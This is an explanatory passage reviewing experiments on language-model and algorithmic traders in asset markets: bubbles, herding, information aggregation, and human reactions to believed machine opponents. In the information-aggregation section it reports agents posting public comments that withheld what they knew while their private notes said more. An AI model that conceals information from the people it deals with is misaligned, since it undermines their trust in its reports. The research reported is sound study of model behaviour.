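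This obedience makes it harder to compare agents with paid human players. "Maximise your earnings" is only one of the instructions an agent receives, and a line in the prompt about being an optimist can outweigh it.

### When forecasts set the price

In another type of experiment, six players forecast the price of a good instead of trading it. A formula calculates the actual price from their average forecast, and players earn more the closer their forecasts are to that price. The formula stands in for traders who act on the forecasts, so markets differ only in the players' expectations.

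With positive feedback, a higher forecast leads to a higher price. Markets for shares and houses work like this, because people who expect prices to rise buy now, which pushes prices up. With negative feedback, a higher forecast leads to a lower price. For example, farmers who expect a high wheat price plant more wheat, and the larger harvest lowers the price.

In a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a human experiment that Heemeijer and others had published in 2009. Apart from a little random noise, the formulas were:

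- positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)
- negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 in both markets. If everyone forecasts 81, the price is 80 with positive feedback and 40 with negative feedback. A forecaster earns up to 1,300 points a round, and nothing if the error is more than 7. With positive feedback, the forecast of 81 is off by 1 and earns 98% of the maximum. Players therefore have little reason to abandon it, although the price is a third too high. With negative feedback, the same forecast earns nothing, and players learn quickly.

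With negative feedback, people's prices usually settled at 60 within ten rounds. With positive feedback, their prices swung widely, and in two of the three markets that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues display, they hadn't settled at 60 after 50 rounds. GPT-4's prices took 10 to 15 rounds to settle with negative feedback and stabilised slightly above 60 with positive feedback. GPT-3.5's prices took about 25 rounds to settle with negative feedback and drifted up and down in long waves with positive feedback.

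The researchers also estimated how much of the latest price change each forecaster expected to continue. For people, the average was 0.67 with positive feedback, so a rise of 10 added 6.7 to the forecast. With negative feedback, it was zero. The estimates for GPT-4 were close to both figures, while GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did. But the agents were again more alike than people, who fell into two groups under positive feedback. Some started from the last price and added the trend, and others also gave weight to their own previous forecast.

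One GPT-3.5 bubble ended when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.50, while writing that it expected the price to rise further. The randomness setting was high, and the fall seems to have started by accident. An agent's written explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to any single decision, even though Ouyang and Sui found that such explanations predict orders on average.

### Bubbles at fifteen times the value

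Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested fifteen models in a positive-feedback market that Hommes and others had designed for people in 2008. The fundamental value is again 60 and the price formula is nearly identical, but players forecast the price one round further ahead.

This small change matters a lot. Suppose the price has just risen from 200 to 220, and everyone expects growth of 10% a round to continue. In the 2009 market, they forecast 242 for the coming round and the formula gives a price of 233, so growth slows to 6% and the trend fades by itself. In the 2008 market, they have to forecast the round after that, so they forecast 266. The formula then gives a price of 256, and growth speeds up to 17%. Once growth exceeds the interest rate of 5% in this market, trend-following keeps speeding it up until the forecasts hit a cap of 1,000, which players learn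 about only when they try to exceed it.

Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times fundamental value, for at least three rounds. The table compares people with eight of the models.

| Six copies of | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
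| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also stayed at 60. The remaining six models formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts.

Economists distinguish bubbles like these from rational ones, in which the gap between price and fundamental value grows at exactly the interest rate, so every buyer breaks even as long as there is another buyer, as Maya would by reselling at 28.70. The gap grew faster than the interest rate in four of the five human bubbles and in nearly all of Qwen3-14B's.

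Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extend an accelerating trend but don't work out that the asset's fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. Their best evidence is that Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its reasoning mode. The explanation is less well supported as a general rule, because the reasoning model o3 produced a bubble in all six of its markets, while GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, produced none.

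Models that are stable on their own don't necessarily stabilise others. Saxena and colleagues combined six different models in one market, of which only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think form bubbles by themselves. They ran the market 50 times, changing only the random seed, and about half of the runs produced a bubble. Some of these bubbles came after 25 fairly calm rounds.

They then placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting 60, but started to follow the trend after this earned them nothing. GPT-5 Mini moved gradually and slowed the bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast, which earned it 536 points a round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, and made the bubbles sharper.

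This switch makes sense under the reward rule, because a forecaster who says 60 while the price is 500 is wrong, however sound the reasoning. In the Caltech market, by contrast, a player who sells at 28 and keeps the cash ends up with twice as much as the buyer who holds on to the share. But that player can sell only the shares they own, and has no further influence on the price after selling them all.

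### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a bubble. Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14, even 15. By Saxena and colleagues' standard, the price in the Caltech market would have to stay above 70, and neither the average human market nor any of the fourteen models came near that. Everything Ouyang and Sui measured is compatible with Henning and colleagues' main result, that language models misprice this asset much less than people do.

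The choice of model explains most of the remaining differences in results. Results vary more between models within a study than between studies, and Llama went from the worst bubble to almost none after a version update. Henning and colleagues generalise about language models from six models, two of which did far better than the other four.

The choice of model doesn't explain everything, because two models appear in both Caltech-style studies with very different results. The squared deviation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.5 in one study and 18.5 in Ouyang and Sui's, and that of GPT-4o was 0.8 and 27.6. Ouyang and Sui's prompt should have kept the price closer to the fundamental value of 14, because it called the agents rational, gave them that value and asked them after the practice rounds whether they had bought above it.

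Two other details could have had the opposite effect. The market summary in Ouyang and Sui's prompt covers only the last three rounds, so an agent in the middle of a bubble sees prices rising but not where they started. Henning and colleagues restricted orders to within 20% of the last price, which limits how fast a bubble can grow. Chance may also have contributed, since they ran only three markets per model. Neither study ran both prompts on the same version of one model, which would be an inexpensive way to settle the matter.

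The effect of memory depends on the experiment. GPT-4 did not converge under either kind of feedback when it was given only its most recent answer, but it did when given its last three. Saxena and colleagues also varied memory, and their results held.

Market rules can reverse a model's ranking, so a model that looks safe in one market can be dangerous in another. GPT-4o mini was among the worst in Ouyang and Sui's trading market but formed no bubbles in *Machine Spirits*, where smaller and older models were often too unsophisticated to extrapolate aggressively.

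Finally, a model may recognise a famous experiment from its training data. Saxena and colleagues asked each model to identify the experiment from the instructions and searched the agents' explanations for signs of prior knowledge. Most of the stronger models identified the experiment or its main result, though none could state how high the price had gone. Gemini 3 Flash also referred to the price formula, which its instructions did not include.

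Recognising the experiment did not make the models imitate people. Gemini 3 Flash had prior knowledge of the human bubbles and still forecast 60, while Qwen3-14B showed no sign of such knowledge and came closest to the human results. Saxena and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge doesn't drive the models' core behaviour. However, all three models that kept the price at or near 60 had some prior knowledge, and training data that describe the experiment may also contain the right answer. These models can also calculate the answer by dividing 3 by 0.05, so it is hard to tell whether they recalled it or calculated it without testing them in an unfamiliar market.

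### Language models in place of human subjects

Agents are cheaper than people and available in any number, which makes them attractive substitutes in experiments, but early results were discouraging. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024) reports that language models, unlike people, failed to reach competitive equilibrium. Henning and colleagues advise against using them to replace human participants or even to pilot a study. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues are more hopeful because their agents reproduced the difference between positive and negative feedback.

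Economic models usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average. Saxena and colleagues claim only that a market of Qwen3-14B agents resembles the human one more closely than that assumption does. This seems correct for the frequency and height of bubbles, but the timing is wrong. Human bubbles took more than twice as long to build and then collapsed much faster, so a researcher who used Qwen3-14B to study crashes would get a misleading answer.

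Selection is also a problem. With fifteen models to choose from, one will probably resemble people in any given experiment, but GPT-4o mini shows that a match in one experiment is a poor guide to the next. Researchers can also vary the prompt, and a few sentences in it moved Ouyang and Sui's average price from 14 to 22. To show that a model can stand in for people, researchers would have to fix the model and prompt, then predict the results of a human experiment that hasn't taken place yet. A match with Hommes's markets from 2008 is much weaker evidence, especially for a model like o3 that recognises them.

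Even a model that matches people's average behaviour could fail as a substitute for them, because Henning and colleagues and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues both found that the agents varied too little. Variety affects market results because a trade in shares needs a buyer and a seller who disagree, and a bubble lasts longer if some traders expect the rise to continue while others have already sold. Mixing several models adds variety, but the half-and-half outcome of the six-model market came from differences between Qwen, Gemini and the rest, and nothing suggests that people differ in the same ways.

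Henning and colleagues' warning about pilots may be too strict for some purposes. Agents can reveal that an instruction is ambiguous or that a price formula misbehaves at high values, whether or not they trade like people. But experimenters can't yet use them to predict the size of a human bubble. For the Caltech asset, the typical distance from fundamental value was 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.1 with GPT-3.5, compared with a human average of 20.7.

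## Private information and herding

In the markets in the previous section, everyone could work out what the asset was worth. Usually traders know different things, and each can learn something by watching the others trade. Herding means copying other traders instead of using one's own information, which is sometimes a mistake and sometimes the most profitable choice. Researchers can tell which it is by using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

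### When following the crowd pays

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so its price starts at 50. Traders take turns to buy or sell one unit, or pass. Each has a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. A computer acts as market maker. It takes the other side of every trade and sets the price at the asset's expected value, given the trades so far.

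The calculation is easiest with odds, which start at 1 to 1. A good signal is 7/3 times as likely when the asset is worth 100 as when it is worth 0, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. A bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. Nina goes first and buys. The market maker infers that her signal was good, so the odds become 7 to 3 and the price rises to 70. Omar goes next and has a bad signal. He also infers that Nina's signal was good, but his own cancels it (7/3 × 3/7 = 1), so he values the asset at 50 and should sell at 70. If his signal were good, he would value the asset at 84 and should buy.

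After any sequence of trades, the price already reflects what those trades reveal. A good signal therefore always raises a trader's valuation above the price and a bad one always lowers it below, so no trader gains by ignoring their signal.

Suppose instead that the price stays at 50. Nina and Omar both buy, and Petra then receives a bad signal. She values the asset at 70, so she buys despite her signal. Her purchase reveals nothing about her signal, so the next trader is in the same position, and everyone buys from then on. Economists call this an information cascade. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two signals are both wrong and start a cascade.

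Real prices respond to trades, but they can move too slowly to prevent herding. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that this can happen when the market is unsure whether there is any news. Suppose there is a 15% chance that news has changed an asset's value to 0 or 100. Otherwise it is worth 50, and all trades are random. If there is news, 95% of traders receive a signal. A trader who receives one knows there is news, so she gives each earlier trade a 95% chance of reflecting a signal. The market maker gives it only about 14% (0.15 × 0.95), and so adjusts the price cautiously.

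| Purchases so far | News certain: price | News certain: value to a trader with a bad signal | News in doubt: price | News in doubt: value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 93 | 84 | 62 | 83 |

When news is in doubt, Petra should buy after two purchases even if her signal is bad, because the asset is worth 69 to her and costs 58. The last row assumes that all three buyers acted on their signals. If the third buyer was only following the others, the fourth trader learns nothing from that purchase and still values the asset at 69 with a bad signal. The price keeps rising, however, and after five purchases it also reaches 69, so private signals matter again. Avery and Zemsky conclude that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market discounts what trades reveal while the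 herding lasts.

### Financial professionals

To identify herding, a researcher has to know what a trader would have done with the opposite signal. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2009) therefore asked each participant for two decisions, one for each possible signal. The participants were 32 employees of financial institutions in London, who traded in groups of eight for real money and played both versions of the market, with the probabilities used above.

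Cipriani and Guarino found that the professionals seldom herded when news was certain, as theory predicts and as students had also seldom done. Some traded against the trend regardless of their signal, which theory does not predict. When news was in doubt, the professionals herded more, but less than theory predicts.

They later looked for the same behaviour in a real share, Ashland Inc., which traded on the New York Stock Exchange, using data from 1995. Those buyers could not be asked for a second decision, so the method in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* infers herding from the pattern of trades, using a model that includes uncertainty about news. On average, 2% of buyers and 4% of sellers were herding, but on about one news day in nine, more than 10% of sellers were. The estimated loss of accuracy averaged 4% of the share's expected value, which is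 large for so little herding. The estimate depends on the model being right about why people trade.

### Language models in the same experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, replaced the 32 professionals with language-model agents. They ran the experiment separately with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The agents received the price, the trading history and their own earlier decisions and reasons. The table gives the percentage of decisions of each type.

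| Decision | News certain: people | News certain: models | News in doubt: people | News in doubt: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, good or bad | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, pass on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Pass on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

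Hansen and Lee call the first row rational and the third cascade trading. Their results differ between versions of the paper. In a preliminary draft of July 2025, which covered three models, 56 to 92% of the agents' decisions were rational and 0 to 5% were cascades. The Federal Reserve working paper of September 2025, which added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reports 61 to 97% and 0 to 9%, as does the 2026 draft. All versions report human cascades at around 20%, which matches only the market where news is certain.

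The models also varied widely around the average. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, but Nova Pro did so in 38% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%, both below the professionals' 46%.

None of the agents herded in either market. All their cascades went against the trend. The agents' written explanations suggest this was because most of them ignored the trading history. They valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. When a price had fallen to 15.52, for instance, two agents decided to buy on either signal because they still valued the asset at 30 with a bad one.

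This habit explains most of the results in the table. When traders know there is news, the price reaches 70 after a single purchase. An agent that values the asset at 70 expects no gain from trading and passes. After two purchases the price is 84, so the agent sells even with a good signal. When traders are unsure whether there is news, the price doesn't pass 70 until purchases outnumber sales by six, so the same agent follows its signal almost every time and is scored as rational. A two-line program that bought below 70 on a good signal and sold above 30 on a bad signal would do about as well.

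Llama 3 is an exception because its explanations rarely contained the calculation. It tended to write that a good signal made the high value likely and that buying was therefore a good deal. Trading on the signal with little regard for the price is the best policy when news is certain.

"Rational" is therefore a misleading name for the first row when news is in doubt. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the agents' decisions in that market. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. The asset was worth 96 to a trader with a good signal and 83 to one with a bad signal, so buying was the better choice with either signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the values at 70 and 30, and chose to sell on a bad signal.

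People missed most of these opportunities too. Hansen and Lee estimate that herding would have been profitable in 39.5% of the professionals' decisions, and that they herded profitably in 4% and unprofitably in 2%. These figures are rough because Hansen and Lee had to simulate the trading histories behind the published human results. In their simulation, people traded against the trend in 2.4% of decisions, whereas Cipriani and Guarino report that this behaviour disappeared when news was in doubt.

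### Attempts to make the agents herd

Hansen and Lee tried several ways of changing the agents' behaviour. They told the agents to act as a typical human driven partly by greed and fear, as a professional trader or as a robo-adviser. They made the experimental currency worthless, then worth a million pounds a unit. They also extended the rounds from eight trades to twenty. Herding stayed at or close to zero throughout. The personas had little effect because the agents ignored them in their reasoning. In Lopez-Lira's stock market, by contrast, the agents stuck to their assigned roles even when they lost money.

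Telling the agents when herding was optimal did work. When news was in doubt, they then herded in 47% of decisions. Herding was optimal in 82%, a larger share than before because the agents' own herding changed the trading history. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experimental currency. Hansen and Lee treat this prompt as a stand-in for the fine-tuning a financial firm would do, but it is a generous stand-in because the prompt gives the agents the answer. No firm knows at each moment whether the crowd is right, and Hansen and Lee accept that such guidance would be hard to provide outside the laboratory.

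They also simulated what each pattern of behaviour would do to prices over 100 trades, assuming the behaviour stayed the same throughout. Prices approached the true value faster with the ordinary agents than with people, and an equal mix of the two also did well. The typical market was most accurate with the agents that had been told when to herd, but their average error never fell to zero. In three quarters of those markets, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value. In the worst, a cascade that began with a wrong signal left the price off by 99.99.

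Haoyang Liu, who discussed *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a central-bank conference, suggests in a commentary that the models may have learned not to herd from the finance professionals AI companies pay to help train them. That is possible, but neglect of the trading history is enough to explain the results for the two Claude models, which valued the asset from the signal alone in 99% of their explanations. This neglect also explains why they traded against the trend, which training against herding would not. Liu also notes that the human results are from before 2009, and professionals may behave differently now.

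### Does the agents' information reach the price?

An agent that ignores other people's trades cannot herd, but it also cannot learn from those trades. Markets depend on such learning when each trader has only part of the relevant information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can learn this way.

Three agents trade a security that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Each agent receives a piece of private information, and together the three pieces determine the answer. The agents take turns trading with an automated market maker, which accepts every order and moves the price by a fixed formula. Each prompt lists how far different orders would move the price, so the agents don't have to calculate this. If the agents reason well, the price should end up close to the correct value, 1 or 0.

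Galanis used four information structures of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, each agent needs to work out only one other agent's information. The hardest is a version of the dirty-faces puzzle, in which three people can see each other's faces but not their own, and know that at least one face is dirty. Suppose Ida sees that Jon's face is dirty and Kim's is clean. If Ida's face were clean too, Jon would see two clean faces and know at once that his own was dirty. Jon says nothing, so Ida's face must be dirty. If all three faces are dirty, each person has to reason one step further, about what a second person would have concluded from the third's silence. In the market, the agents have to draw such conclusions from each other's trades.

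The main experiment, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and eight small or older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the two easier structures, the median price of the correct answer was almost 1. It was 0.73 in the third structure and 0.50, no better than chance, in the hardest. Averages were poor in all four structures because about a fifth of the markets went badly wrong.

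Galanis then varied the conditions:

- Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, which gave each agent one, two or three turns. More turns did not improve accuracy.
- Some prompts told agents to maximise their payoff over all remaining rounds instead of the current one. This made no difference.
- Some agents could post public comments. This did not help either.
- In a second set of 1,728 markets, agents first read a summary of what had and hadn't worked in the first set. They did no better.

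Comments and long-term planning probably had no effect because the agents couldn't make use of the comments and extra turns. The theory that Galanis was testing also predicts no effect, since fully rational traders would get these prices right either way. But it predicts success in the hardest structure too, where the agents failed and had plenty of room to improve.

Their messages support this. In their posted comments, agents wrote much less than in their private notes and often withheld what they knew. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if each were the last, even in markets that had nine rounds. Galanis takes this as a failure to plan ahead. The agents traded in a fixed order, and the third agent traded in all three of those rounds, so the pattern may partly reflect that agent's position. However, the other two didn't become more open on their own last turns, when honesty could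 not have hurt them.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the correct answer more often than the older models in the three easier structures. In the hardest structure they failed about as often, but less harmfully, with prices near 0.5 instead of close to the wrong answer.

Galanis did not run markets with people, but compares the result with experiments on reasoning games, in which most people reason at most two steps about what others think. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth, who analysed 664 experimental markets with human traders and found that prices contained less than half of the traders' private information.

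These results make Hansen and Lee's main finding look dated. Their 2026 draft relies on models that mostly disregarded other traders' actions, while the newer models in Galanis's markets evidently learned something from them. Rational herding also depends on the ability to infer what others know. A model that can infer the asset is worth 83 despite a bad signal will buy it at 62, so better reasoning could produce more herding.

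### People and programs forecasting together

Markets can also combine information that people and machines obtain in different ways. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran prediction markets on whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. They compared markets of people, markets of artificial agents and hybrid markets with both.

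Chakravorti and colleagues trained their agents, which were not language models, on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistical evidence and where it appeared. Each agent represented one training paper and bought only one kind of contract, "will replicate" or "will not replicate". It bought when a new paper's features were close enough to those of its training paper and the price was low enough. The human traders worked in the relevant field and could read the whole paper. In the hybrid markets, each person had $25 and each agent had $500, and the researchers adjusted the market so that neither group would dominate. Trading lasted 12 hours.

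The test covered 30 studies, five in each of six fields. Error was the distance between the final price and the outcome, so a price of 0.70 for a finding that replicated gives an error of 0.30. The hybrid markets were at least as accurate as the agents' markets in economics, sociology, psychology and political science, but less accurate in marketing and education.

The human traders apparently contributed something that the 41 features did not capture. But with five studies per field, one surprising outcome can change the ranking. The exceptions are also odd, because people should help most where the agents have the least experience, and only five of the 402 training studies were in education. The result is therefore better evidence for hybrid markets in general than for any claim about particular fields.

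### Herding and correlation

Traders can all do the same thing without herding. Suppose nine traders each study a company independently and reach the right conclusion 70% of the time. All nine will be wrong together about once in 51,000 cases. If they instead all ask the same language model, which is also right 70% of the time, and get the same answer, they will all be wrong together in 30% of cases. This isn't herding, because none of them has looked at what the others did. In Cipriani and Guarino's experiment, each would count as following a private signal.

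The difference affects prices. If a market maker treated nine purchases based on one shared opinion as independent, they would set the price at 99.95 when the asset was worth 70.

Hansen and Lee's experiment could not produce this problem, because a computer drew a separate signal for each trader. They argue that agents who rely on private information may make reactions to news more varied, but acknowledge that reactions would become more alike if traders used AI to decide whether the news was good or bad. Liu asks what private information an AI agent would have, given that nearly everything available to it is public. If agents have very little, low rates of herding are almost no evidence of whether they will trade alike.

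In one of Hansen and Lee's variations, agents made the same error without copying each other. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used green for good and red for bad, the agents followed their signals as before. When they reversed these colours, so that red meant good, the share of rational decisions with news in doubt fell from 99% to 51%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected and Nova Pro was barely affected, while Llama 3 often bought on either signal. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents always bought on bad news and sold on good news, although the instructions stated what the colours meant.

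## How people trade when they believe a machine is on the other side

In the herding experiments, a trader's best choice depended on what she believed the others knew. It can also depend on whether she believes they are people or machines. A program can therefore affect a market both through its own trades and by changing how people trade when they believe it is there.

The two effects can work against each other. In 2006, Grossklags and Schmidt ran a prediction market with a program that exploited inconsistent prices. When they didn't tell people about the program, prices were less accurate than in a market without one. When they did, prices moved closer to the true values. According to the explanation Bao and colleagues report, the program took trading opportunities away from people, and those who knew about it bid more conservatively. But only the people in the announced market had learned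 anything about trading programs, and that knowledge alone could have changed how they traded.

### Smaller bubbles without a machine

To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter has to change only what people are told. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, did this at the University of Jena with three versions of one market. The journal version (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018) reports the same main result.

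| Version | What participants heard | Who traded |
|---|---|---|
| A | No program will take part | Six people |
| B | A program may take part | Six people |
| C | A program may take part | Five people and a program |

People traded only with other people in both versions A and B, so the difference between the two shows the effect of the belief. Version C was included mainly to make the announcement in version B truthful.

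The 216 participants were all men, and most were students. Each version had 12 groups, and each group played the market twice. Everyone started with four shares and 720 units of cash. A share paid an average dividend of 24 in each of 15 one-minute rounds and was worthless afterwards, so its fundamental value started at 360 and fell by 24 a round. Participants had a printed table of these values.

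Farjam and Kirchkamp also wanted participants to have similar ideas about what a trading program does. They asked 12 earlier participants how a program would trade in this market and made a word cloud from the answers. They showed the cloud to everyone in the main experiment, including those in version A, and said that the program followed it. They also said that a person who wasn't trading would receive the program's profits, so nobody had a reason to treat the program less kindly than a human trader.

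Prices started below fundamental value, rose above it and then fell back. Farjam and Kirchkamp estimate the size of this mispricing, relative to the average pattern, at 1.05 when people could rule out a program and 0.75 when they couldn't. The possibility of a program thus reduced mispricing by a little over a quarter. Mispricing here includes both the underpricing in the early rounds and the bubble. Price jumps from one trade to the next also seemed smaller when a program was possible, but that difference could be due to chance.

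The estimated odds of 20,000 to 1 that the announcement reduced bubbles are probably too high. The statistical model allows for chance differences between groups in the overall price level, but not in bubble size. Some groups produce much larger bubbles than others for no apparent reason, and with 12 groups on each side, that variation could account for part of the difference.

After trading, only 13 of the 72 people in version B said they thought a program had taken part. Farjam and Kirchkamp take this as evidence that people were uncertain, as intended. The question allowed only yes or no, so someone who thought a program was 40% likely would have answered no. Either a fairly weak suspicion was enough to change how people traded, or the suspicion was stronger at the start.

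### Rational opponents or calmer traders

Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest two possible reasons for the effect but did not test them. One is that people expect programs to be more rational than other people. Overpaying for a share in the hope of reselling it is riskier if the other traders might be programs that can calculate its value.

Two other experiments fit this explanation. Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014) asked all their participants questions about how the market worked. They reminded some groups that the other traders had answered the same questions, and bubbles were smaller in those groups. Akiyama and others had one person trade with five programs, and told that person that the programs would trade at fundamental value. No bubbles formed, but the programs' trades would have held the price down whatever the person believed.

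The other possible reason is that people get less excited when they play against computers, as studies of video games have found, and excitement tends to make bubbles larger. Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, tested whether people react less emotionally to artificial traders, using questionnaires, skin and pulse sensors, and software that reads facial expressions. They told participants that none, four or seven of the eight traders in their market were artificial. People had milder emotional reactions when there were more artificial traders, but the bubbles were larger.

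This doesn't contradict Farjam and Kirchkamp, because the artificial traders in Cominelli and colleagues' experiment actually traded. Up to five of them imitated inexperienced people, who are known to produce bubbles, so the researchers expected larger bubbles. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the belief on prices, and it included only three markets without artificial traders.

### Later tests of the announcement

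Later experiments have not clearly confirmed the effect. Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, also varied only the instructions. Some groups were told nothing about programs, while others were told they might trade with a program acting as a market maker or a spoofer. A spoofer misleads other traders by placing orders it is designed to cancel.

People who read about either program made initial price forecasts further from fundamental value. Their forecasts were also more volatile, and they waited longer before placing their first order. Bao and colleagues conclude that the announcements had no effect on prices, though they also write that prices deviated more from fundamental value afterward. Either way, the announcements did not make prices more accurate. People reacted similarly to the two programs, even though a spoofer takes advantage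 of them and a market maker makes it easier for them to trade. They may have been reacting more to the thought of an unfamiliar machine than to its strategy.

In *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) tested the effect of announcing a program, as part of a larger experiment on programs that exploit price differences between two related shares. In 16 sessions, only people traded, but the instructions for half of these sessions said that a program might take part, without revealing its strategy. The announcement had no significant effect, and later papers cite this result as evidence against Farjam and Kirchkamp.

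The figures are surprisingly close to Farjam and Kirchkamp's. Average mispricing was 0.43 of fundamental value without the announcement and 0.32 with it, a reduction of about a quarter. The inconsistency between the prices of the two shares also fell by about a quarter, from 0.37 to 0.27. With eight sessions per condition, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 and 0.60). But a test this small would probably miss a real effect of the same size, so it is weak evidence against one. Prices in these markets were also below fundamental value on average, which left few bubbles for the announcement to shrink.

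In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, participants could use simple trading programs, and everyone knew that others might be using them. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading. But programs took part in at least two thirds of the trades, so their trading could have cancelled out any calming effect of believing that others might be using them.

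Differences in how the studies described the program may explain some of the disagreement. Farjam and Kirchkamp's participants saw a picture of the program based on the ideas of people like themselves. Angerer and colleagues' participants learned nothing about the program's strategy, and some of Jacob Leal and Hanaki's read about a manipulator. If the effect depends on expecting a rational opponent, only the first description had much chance of producing it.

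Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that policymakers could reduce bubbles by emphasising to human traders that they share the market with programs. The later results don't support such a policy yet. Many traders would also learn nothing new from a reminder, because programs already do most of the trading on large exchanges.

### Guessing a number against chatbots

None of these experiments involved language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied people's beliefs about language models in a game without trading. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie share the prize.

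Suppose that Lena expects both of the others to choose 50. If she chooses 29, the average is 43 and two thirds of that is 28.7, so she is almost exactly on target. But if she thinks the others will reason the same way, she should go lower:

| Lena expects both others to choose | Her choice | Average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 43.0 | 28.7 |
| 29 | 17 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 17 | 10 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
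| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning stops only at zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. A player's choice is therefore a clue to how far she expects the others to reason. Economists often treat the game as a simplified financial market, because a trader who buys in a bubble also has to guess how far ahead the others are thinking.

In April 2024, 72 students played this game against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. They didn't see any results until the end. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by an average of 18, and 38% chose a higher number, by an average of 7.

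Much of the shift came from people who chose zero. Three students did so against people and 11 against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes asked for their reasons, six of the 11 said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, perhaps because the models had seen similar tasks. Four expected cooperation, since the players would share the prize if everyone chose zero. One thought the models would cooperate at least with each other. More of the students therefore expected reasoning than cooperation, but there were only 11 of them.

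Students who were good at strategic reasoning were more likely to choose zero against the models. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper's figures imply 12 students in this group in one place and 17 in another.

The order of play is a larger problem. Every student played against people before playing against the models, so some may have worked out the game in between. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was also the first task. Without that session, the average choice was only 4 points lower against the models, which could be due to chance. Choices of zero still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this result is borderline (p = 0.066). The instructions also called the models "advanced", which may have contributed to the difference.

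The students who expected deep reasoning were wrong about these models. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both chose 50. The students lost nothing by this mistake, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. A similar mistake in an asset market could be expensive, because a trader who sells early, expecting machines to end a bubble, will miss further gains if the machines keep buying.

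### When knowing makes no difference

By contrast, in a pricing experiment by Normann and Sternberg, knowing that one seller was an algorithm did not significantly affect how high sellers kept their prices. Differences between the games could explain the contrasting results.

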